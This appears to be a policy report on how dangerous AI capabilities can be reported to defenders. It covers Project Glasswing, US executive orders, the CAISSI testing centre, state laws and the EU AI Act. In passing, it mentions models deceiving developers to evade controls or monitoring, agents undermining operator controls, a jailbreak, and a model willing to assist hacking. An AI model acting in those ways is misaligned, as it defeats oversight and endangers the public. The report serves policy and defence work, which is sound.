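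Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, set out a shorter version for the US Congress. A report would take this route:

1. A finder sees evidence of a dangerous capability. The finder could be on the developer's own staff, a hired evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder tells a coordinator, preferably a government office, and normally the developer as well.
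3. The coordinator decides how serious the report is and sends it to the working group for that kind of hazard.
4. The working group, which brings companies and outside experts together under a lead agency, tests the claim and plans a response.
5. Defenders act on the plan, ideally before the public hears of the capability.

CDDC proposes a single place to report findings but divides the response among agencies, because no one office can be expected to understand both viruses and power stations. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, would lead on biological weapons, and the cybersecurity agency CISA on cyberattacks. The coordinator would handle hazards that no agency owns, such as models that act autonomously. If a threat could kill hundreds of people, the President and the National Security Council would take over.

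Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. They wanted to put it in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. If the government did not create the office, an independent organisation could do the job, much as CERT/CC does for software.

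CDDC's designers found four gaps in the arrangements of 2024:

- Evaluation: tests for dangerous capabilities were unreliable, and experts did not agree on which capabilities were dangerous. CDDC assumes that tests will improve and does not try to improve them.
- Reporting: finders had good reasons to keep quiet. Companies feared leaks of trade secrets, many employees had signed non-disclosure agreements, and a researcher who confirmed a capability might break the law by doing so.
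- Coordination: no US office had both the job of distributing such reports and the resources to do it.
- Defence: no agency clearly owned some of the newer hazards, such as deception by models.

Everything in CDDC is meant to give defenders time, which it can do only while the people who would misuse the capability either do not yet know it exists or cannot get a model that has it. For hazards that involve losing control of a model, the people who hold it also need security good enough to contain it.

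A finder can use these conditions to judge how much a private report is likely to achieve. If the model's weights are public, people are protected only while attackers don't know about the capability, and a single social media post could reveal it. If the developer has already advertised the capability, protection depends entirely on restricting access to the model. If the weights are public and the capability has been advertised, defenders will have to work at the same time as attackers, and secrecy will protect little.

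The design also relied on Executive Order 14110, in which President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report some test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Kraprayoon and colleagues had foreseen this and wanted Congress to put the requirement into law, with voluntary agreements between companies and the coordinator as a fallback.

#### An imaginary biological tool

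CDDC's designers worked through a case in which a developer is preparing a new version of an AI tool for biological design. Few designs from earlier versions worked in the laboratory, but each version has done better than the last. Academic biosecurity researchers test the new version before its release and find that it could help someone develop a more dangerous virus. The tool's designs might also be too unlike known pathogens for DNA synthesis companies to recognise. Forecasts suggest that many more people could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

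The researchers tell the developer, which may be legally required to inform the coordinator. If it doesn't, the researchers can do so themselves as whistleblowers. The working group's lead agency tests the finding in a military laboratory. Other agencies work out what kinds of pathogen the tool could produce and strengthen defences against them.

The longer response involves many more people. Agencies ask the developer to check who its users are and to limit access to those with a legitimate purpose. DNA synthesis companies and researchers develop screening that does not depend on resemblance to known pathogens. The government might also require every design to carry a signed digital certificate recording the user's request, which a DNA company could inspect before filling an order. Another agency studies whether the tool could help design vaccines.

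Most of this work falls to people who had nothing to do with the tool. But the scenario depends heavily on timing, because CDDC's designers elsewhere describe the tool as open-source. The developer can restrict the new version only if the researchers report their finding before the release. After that, access controls would not stop people who already had a copy. Those people could also remove the certificates, so certificates would help only if DNA companies refused orders without one.

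### Which information each recipient should get

A report suitable for a health agency may contain much more than a rival developer should see. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, divided the information by recipient. Only governments would learn how a company trains its models, where it expects to deploy them and what computing power it uses. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about dangerous capabilities, incidents and safeguards.

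To prevent free-riding, other developers would get this information only if they contributed their own. Companies could report hazards anonymously to rivals and outside experts, but would have to identify themselves to government bodies that had proved they could keep information confidential.

CDDC's designers wanted to leave model architecture, data and training techniques out of reports, because companies treat these as trade secrets and a thief could use them to build a competing model. Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to have this information, since regulators can't assess a system they don't understand. That is a sound argument for routine supervision. For an urgent warning, CDDC's approach seems better, because a water company can prepare for a new kind of attack without knowing how the model behind it was trained.

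The division that Kolt and colleagues propose also protects commercial secrets more consistently than dangerous ones. In their biosecurity example, only governments see the list of biology papers in a model's training data, while rivals and outside experts may see test results showing that the model can assist with weapons. The test results are probably more dangerous than the list. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and they would let a developer share its most sensitive findings with only some agencies.

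Their framework is for developers, who have information to exchange. CDDC offers a single address for reports, which better suits an outside researcher with one alarming result.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In early 2026 Anthropic had to decide whom to tell about what its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written attacks for many of them with almost no human help. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

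According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose to give the model to selected defenders instead of making it generally available. It announced the programme on 7 April with 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

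CDDC's designers had imagined a similar discovery two years earlier. In their cyber scenario, a developer notices partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to the coordinator and tightens its security. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws across several industries so that their owners can patch them. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

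Project Glasswing also let defenders use a capability first, but it had no coordinator between the finder and the defenders. Anthropic chose the members itself, though it was talking to US officials about the model. It also announced the capability publicly on the first day, so potential attackers knew what to look for and only the access restrictions protected everyone else. One argument for the announcement was that organisations outside the programme needed a reason to patch faster. CDDC's scenario avoids alerting attackers by having a government agency deliver the warning privately, which would be difficult with thousands of organisations.

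Project Glasswing's first members were mostly large technology companies. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had been thinly represented. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. On 6 October, it announced that existing members would move into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, where security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

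The US government intervened in June, but not in the way CDDC's designers had hoped. Hersman (2026) recounts in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, on 12 June. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the cause was a narrow jailbreak. The two sides reached an agreement, and access was restored on 30 June. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls this a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along. She calls the model Mythos 5, whereas Glasswing's members had Mythos Preview, so it is unclear whether they lost access for those 18 days.

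### What the defenders fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, compared with the 22 that Anthropic's earlier model had found for Firefox 148. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

Patching went less well for open-source software. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws and knew of patches for 75. It said the number was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and others had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies using a publicly available Anthropic model on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they did not have to wait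 for a volunteer to fix them.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public record about five months after the launch. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then. Its ledger listed 2,736 individual cases and marked only 202 as fixed, although its dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat his count.

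He also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were genuine, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks because most cases were still open, and withdrawing a mistaken report probably takes less time than repairing a real flaw.

### How long the lead lasts

The first partners had been using the model for several weeks before the April announcement. The end of their lead is harder to date. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would give the original members 8 to 14 months from the launch and the organisations that joined in June about two months less.

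The actual time could be shorter, because the forecast is about many companies, and an attacker needs only one comparable model without safeguards or a stolen copy of Mythos Preview. Open-weight models are the greatest concern. Less than four months after Glasswing began, Moonshot published the weights of K3, which a reviewer had found willing to help with hacking. That willingness doesn't show that K3 is as skilled as Mythos Preview, but an attacker could use even a weaker model against publicly known flaws that many people have not patched.

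The security writer Bruce Schneier doubts that defenders ever had much of a lead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Anthropic accepts that generally available models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting them. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks from beginning to end. If Schneier and Anthropic are both partly right, defenders had a longer lead in building attacks than in finding bugs.

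The value of the lead depends on how quickly people used it. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched open-source flaws when Garrity checked it and 629 on 2 November, an increase of roughly 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need over three years to patch the other 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported by then, even if it found no more. This estimate is crude because Anthropic misses some patches and many of the flaws may be minor. But even if maintainers worked three times as fast, many of the flaws would still be unpatched after the 8 to 14 months.

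### When the recipient wants the capability for itself

Governments have the most authority to respond to a dangerous capability, but they may also have the most use for it. The United States already has a procedure for a similar conflict over software flaws. When an agency discovers a flaw, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for intelligence and law enforcement. Secrecy can leave citizens' software unpatched. The "equities" are the competing interests in the decision. According to Aspen Digital, governments created such processes to balance national security with the concerns of their citizens.

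An agency could find a capability more tempting than a single flaw, because a secret flaw loses its value once somebody repairs it, but a model that is good at finding flaws can find another. The agency might then want the developer to say little and defenders to learn as late as possible.

Leaving the government out would not remove the temptation, because an intelligence agency can often buy access to the same model. It would also exclude the only recipient that can compel others to act. CDDC's designers suggest that the government credibly signal that it will not turn a reported capability against others, comparing this to the annual reports that countries submit under the Biological Weapons Convention. A finder probably could not verify such a promise.

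A more practical protection is to report the flaws to maintainers and give the government only the evidence that a model can find them. An agency that knows a model is good at attacking browsers does not yet have a browser flaw to use. This separation fails if government staff join the search, as they do in CDDC's cyber scenario, so the developer or the infrastructure operators would need to send each flaw to its owner immediately.

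Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where companies and the government could share classified information. Company data could not be used to punish companies or prosecute people, and the centre would take no part in collecting foreign intelligence. She also wants it to include staff from the National Security Agency and the CIA, so a company would be relying on rules that separate colleagues within the same organisation.

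### Whether early access favours large companies

In an essay published by Aspen Digital, four employees of the telecommunications company Comcast argue that developers should not decide alone who gets early access. No developer knows all the equipment that power companies, banks and phone networks use, so its choices are likely to leave gaps. Companies it leaves out can't tell whether it considered them less important or they lacked connections, and the companies it selects gain an advantage over their competitors.

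The essay calls for public rules on who may apply, what they must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the programme and what happens to members who misuse it. Comcast would benefit from rules that favoured communications companies. But Anthropic's own account of its first group supports the complaint, because communications was among the industries it had covered thinly.

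A good argument for telling large companies first is that one fix by Apple or Microsoft can protect hundreds of millions of people, and that a short list of members makes theft and leaks less likely. This argument is strongest for companies that make widely used software and weaker for banks. Anthropic reports that the model helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which helped the bank and its customer but not customers of other banks.

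The money went mainly to finding flaws, though fixing them soon became the harder part. Anthropic offered $100 million in use of its model, while donations to open-source groups came to $4 million. A developer that wants to include smaller defenders could pay for maintainers' time and publish its selection criteria, even if it keeps the list of members private.

### Whether the warning is an advertisement

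A developer that warns of its model's frightening abilities is also advertising it to customers. Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and objects that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing the details. Anthropic also stood to gain directly, because Glasswing members pay for the model once the free credits run out.

Anthropic's claims can be true even if they also serve as advertising. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, and it is unlikely to have done so to help another company's marketing. For flaws that were still unpatched in April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the details of each flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match shows that Anthropic had written those details by April, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

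The advertising charge is strongest on severity. Garrity looked at findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. He also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who received five findings from Mythos and confirmed one vulnerability. A defender who hears such a warning should ask for a few cases in software they know well, and give more weight to the code owners' decisions than to the model's ratings.

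Outside finders have similar incentives, since an alarming result may bring a researcher attention or funding. They have less to sell, but they usually have weaker evidence.

### When reports arrive faster than anyone can read them

The CDDC proposal warns that a coordinator could receive more reports than it could sort, especially if companies reported everything to avoid blame. It suggests clear thresholds, a standard form and electronic signatures that would move reports from trusted organisations to the front of the queue. The signatures would save time, but they would also put an unknown researcher's report at the back, however important it was.

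Glasswing had a different bottleneck, which was reporting individual flaws to software maintainers. Its capability could have gone into one report, a small addition for an office expecting up to 1,000 a year, but fewer than a tenth of the 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer when Garrity checked. Anthropic used six outside firms to check many of the findings first, and by May the firms and its own staff had assessed 1,752 that looked serious and judged 1,587 genuine. Checking spared maintainers false alarms but delayed the reports, and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

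A coordinator can handle a warning about a capability with a few experts and a secure telephone line, but it would also have to plan for warnings that require thousands of repairs, and for those it would also need people who can make the repairs.

### Whether the approach works in biology

Hersman expects a "Bio Mythos" moment and does not think the response to Mythos would suit it. Cyberattacks are common, so defenders know roughly how a new capability would lead to harm, and they already have organisations for sharing warnings. Biological attacks are rare, much of what governments know about who might attempt one is classified, and export-control laws can make it risky for a company even to report what its model can do. She notes that in 2025 leading models outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one benchmark, though the benchmark tested knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

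Defences also take longer than software patches. The model that finds a software flaw can often write the patch, and serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to fix on average. Someone who designs a vaccine on a computer still has to test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it. In 2020, Britain approved the Pfizer vaccine almost 11 months after the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. In CDDC's scenario, the defenders have 6 to 12 months before others can build a similar tool, and the defenders do not know which virus to prepare for.

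DNA synthesis companies could probably act sooner, because they can change their screening without waiting for the public. Each improvement covers every customer of a company that adopts it, though someone planning harm could look for a company that hasn't. Meanwhile, health agencies can improve outbreak detection and stock general protective equipment, neither of which requires knowing the pathogen.

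Giving defenders early use of the model would also be harder. Mozilla could run Mythos Preview on Firefox and get a list of flaws to fix. A vaccine developer could use a biological model for its own research, but asking it to search for the most dangerous designs would create new hazards, like the list of molecules that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had to protect. Most biological defenders need to know what kind of threat to prepare for, and few need the model or its outputs.

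CDDC allows for cases in which defences are inadequate or impossible, and treats early warning in those cases as a chance to limit the development or spread of the capability itself. In biology that may often be the best use of the warning time, so the developer is a more important recipient than for a cyber capability. An announcement like Glasswing's would also be much harder to justify in biology, because few of the people who heard it could protect themselves.

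## Which official channels accept such reports in late 2026

In 2024, Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (CDDC), in which one office would take reports of dangerous capabilities from anyone and pass them to defenders. Nobody has set up that office, so in late 2026 a finder has to choose from about a dozen government and company channels, most of which exist for other purposes.

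The channels differ mainly in the kind of report they accept. A vulnerability report describes a defect, and an incident report describes something that has already happened. A capability report describes what a model could help someone do, even if the model has no defect and nobody has misused it.

| Channel | Who may report | About what | Required? | Deadline | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
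| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Vulnerabilities, including those in AI systems | No | None for the reporter | Contact vendors, coordinate fixes, publish |
| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | Developers | Cyber capabilities | No | Up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model | Test the model and help choose who gets it early |
| CAISSI, the US testing centre | Mainly developers with agreements | Capabilities and safeguards | No | None published | Test models and advise |
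| California, incident reports | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | Yes for developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Inform state leaders; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| California, risk summaries | Large developers | Catastrophic risk from their internal use of models | Yes | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Monitor the risk |
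| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers | Safety incidents | Yes | 72 hours | Oversee developers; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| EU, notification | Developers | A model that meets the conditions for systemic risk | Yes | Two weeks | Evaluate the model, restrict it or have it withdrawn |
| EU, incident reports | Developers of those models | Serious incidents | Yes | Without undue delay | The same |
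| EU, scientific panel alerts | Members of the panel | A concrete risk, or a model that meets the conditions | No | None | Prompt an official investigation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | No | None published | Change their own models and safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly developers with agreements | Capabilities and safeguards | No | None published | Test models, advise developers and ministers |

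### What an outside finder can use

Suppose a university virologist finds that another organisation's model can coach a beginner through laboratory work that normally takes years to learn. No channel in the table gives her a right to report this and have somebody act on it. She has no software flaw to report to CISA or injury to report to California, and the channels that cover capabilities are set up for reports from developers.

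After telling the developer, she could write to CAISI or the UK institute, since both test models and have staff who could check her claim. If the model is on sale in Europe, she could also send her evidence to a member of the EU's scientific panel, who can ask for an investigation. Each recipient can choose whether to act, so it would be sensible to first send a short description without the results, and ask whether the office will take the matter and how it wants to receive the details.

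Someone who finds a cyber capability is better off, because the capability usually uncovers flaws that somebody can fix. CISA accepts reports of these flaws from anyone. The finder can add a note saying that a model found them, with the number of attempts and the cost, so that evidence of the capability at least reaches a relevant agency. CISA doesn't have to treat the note as a separate report.

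### What CISA takes

CISA accepts reports through VINCE, a platform that it sponsors and Carnegie Mellon University hosts. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* lists AI among the technologies it covers. Reporters who use an unidentifiable email address can still join discussions of the case, though anonymity limits their participation. If a vendor doesn't respond, CISA may publish after 45 days, much as CERT/CC does.

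According to CISA, the legal definition behind the programme covers any feature of a product or process that might help someone get past a security measure. A model is software, and its skill at writing attacks could help with that. Read literally, the definition might therefore cover a capability, whereas the definitions of Transluce and of Sidhpurwala and colleagues exclude most capabilities.

The procedure is much narrower. It follows coordinated vulnerability disclosure, so a report about a capability would stall when the agency asked the vendor for a patch. The agency's authority also concerns critical infrastructure and information systems, so a report about virology would fall outside it.

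Vulnerabilities reported through the disclosure programme are exempt from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which US officials, including CISA's, decide whether to disclose or keep flaws. This should reassure finders who worry that the government will keep a flaw for its own use. But the exemption covers individual flaws, and would not stop an intelligence agency from using a model whose abilities the report had brought to its attention.

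### Executive Order 14409 and the clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities so that several organisations don't scan the same code. It also checks the results, ranks them by importance and helps distribute patches.

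The government launched Gold Eagle, a platform for coordinating vulnerability reports, on 14 July. The White House (2026) said the platform had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities from several industries. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Gold Eagle removes duplicates and validates reports from AI-enabled searches, then discloses them through VINCE. CISA still wants people to use VINCE for traditional reports. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, anyone can report a flaw through VINCE and have it referred to Gold Eagle, so an outside finder probably needs to use only VINCE.

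Gold Eagle looks like the coordinator that CDDC's designers had in mind, since it brings agencies and industry together and sends warnings to defenders. But it handles the individual flaws that a capability uncovers. It could help with the thousands of bugs that Project Glasswing found, but it has no evident role when somebody reports that a new model can find such bugs. It may also be short of money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury, which leads the work, did not specifically request 2027 funds for the clearinghouse.

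### A framework for capabilities that outsiders cannot see

For capabilities, the order separately directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified way to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

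It also called for a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

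The order's wording puts the 30 days before the trusted partners receive the model, so the public might wait considerably longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The order also rules out using this part of it to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

In August, an official told CBS News that the White House's framework for testing AI models was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House did not publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still confidential and that outsiders could not tell what standards companies had to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results or disclose whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his company had submitted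 its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

Secrecy about the test has a reasonable purpose. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. She objects that academic researchers, journalists and smaller companies can't know where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Some developers may not know either, if their staff lack security clearance.

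A university team that got a model to break into a simulated company network would then have no way to compare its result with the government's threshold. It also couldn't find out whether the NSA had already seen the same thing. If the NSA had, a report may be unnecessary, and if it had not, a report may be very important. The order describes no way for the team to ask. Only the developer can start the process, and a developer that doubts its model is dangerous has little reason to.

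The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities. Under the order's wording, a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The unpublished framework might cover more than the order required, but a finder can't rely on that.

Publishing the rules would reveal less secret information than publishing the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also points out that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies are keen to join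 a programme whose rules they don't understand.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the political left and right has asked for the framework to be published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. That omission matters because a government warning could change who gets an open-weight model only in the weeks before its release.

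The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems would attract spies and thieves. An office that received CDDC reports would have attracted them too.

### CAISSI

The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), would be a natural place for an outsider to send a capability finding. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and its name changed because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

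The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). White House officials then had the announcement of the new agreements taken down. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing unnamed sources, that officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order.

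The centre later came under closer political control. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials, also unnamed, who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director.

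Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Critics fear officials will alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. A finder's warning may get a faster response if it reaches the right official in the White House than if it goes through the Commerce Department, but the finder may never learn what happened to it.

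The centre would also struggle with a large number of reports. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent leader. CDDC's designers thought that their coordinator would need about $8 million just to receive and sort reports, with other agencies doing the testing. CAISSI has to pay for testing models out of roughly the same amount.

CAISI has helped write guidance on incidents. ExecutiveGov reports that in October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents take uninstructed actions that undermine their operators' controls. Such incidents are different from the discovery of a hazardous capability.

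### Going straight to a minister

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about safety issues with an Anthropic model directly to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, but people familiar with the administration described him as someone companies trust.

The article appeared on 18 June, six days after the government forced Anthropic to take down two models. That episode suggests that officials can act quickly on a capability when they want to. Amazon was one of the largest companies in the world and did business with Anthropic, and officials would return its calls. The virologist would probably have to find somebody who already had access to officials, perhaps through her university, a national laboratory or a member of Congress.

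### A bill that would make review compulsory

The American AI Security Act would make the voluntary review mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. The bill has no legal force, and if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, and to do so again after substantial changes. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the bill covers more than the executive order. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible extension of 30 more. Developers would generally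 have to follow its recommendations before deployment, but could deploy if the government missed its deadline.

This duty would cover capabilities as well as bugs, because a developer would have to hand over even a model that worked perfectly and had harmed nobody. As MeriTalk describes it, the duty falls on developers, so an outsider who discovered a capability after release would still have no channel for reporting it. Developers would have to return after substantial changes to a model, but people often find new ways of using a model that has not changed.

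### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents in confidence to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the person reporting must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

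Those questions already show the difficulty. A capability has no date, or at best the date of the test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.

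All three require that somebody has been harmed. The statute's fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour. An outsider could seldom see that happen.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request (CalMatters, 2025). They go to the legislature and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the emergency office will publish anonymised summaries each year.

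SB 53 covers capabilities mainly through its rules on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from certain things a model might do, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

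So a developer may have to describe a capability, but it does so on a regular schedule and in its own words. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies do not have to tell the emergency office when a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. A company that discovered such a danger the day after sending its summary could apparently wait three months to report it.

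The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also has an exclusion like the one in Google's bounty rules. It leaves out risks from information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. That seems right for a recipe copied from a textbook. But a developer might also try to apply the exclusion to a model that explains published papers to a beginner, even though the beginner benefits mostly from the coaching.

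When New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, compared with California's usual 15 days. The duty still covers only incidents, so the shorter deadline does not help if none has occurred. An outside finder cannot rely on this office until it says whether it takes reports from the public.

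Congress might override both states' laws. A draft of the Great American AI Act would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government, according to FedScoop. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft could also displace state laws on developers for three years. As described, an incident would again trigger the duty to report, and the federal law could close California's public portal without opening another.

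### How a capability counts under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any other law in force to treating a capability as a hazard in itself. It places extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which Article 3 ties to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model can qualify even if it works exactly as its developer intended and nobody has misused it.

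The Act uses computing power as a stand-in for capability and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

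The notice may contain very little about danger, because a provider can satisfy the condition by stating how much computing power it used. More useful information comes later. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. Companies that have signed the voluntary code of practice also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

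Providers must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities without undue delay. Like California's incident rules, this duty applies after the harm has occurred. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

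The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, is more promising for a finder. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts, but it doesn't have to identify a defect or an injury.

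An outsider can't issue an alert but can give a panel member the facts for one. The panel might decline, and it has no duty to answer unsolicited letters. Under Article 89, a company that has built a product on the model has a formal right to complain that the provider has broken the Act. If the virologist knows such a company, it could lodge the complaint, but it would have to allege a breach as well as a danger.

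After an alert, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. These powers have applied only since August 2026, so it is too early to say how the Commission will use them. They are strong against a hosted model but would not reach copies of an open-weight model people have already downloaded.

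### Companies and the British institute

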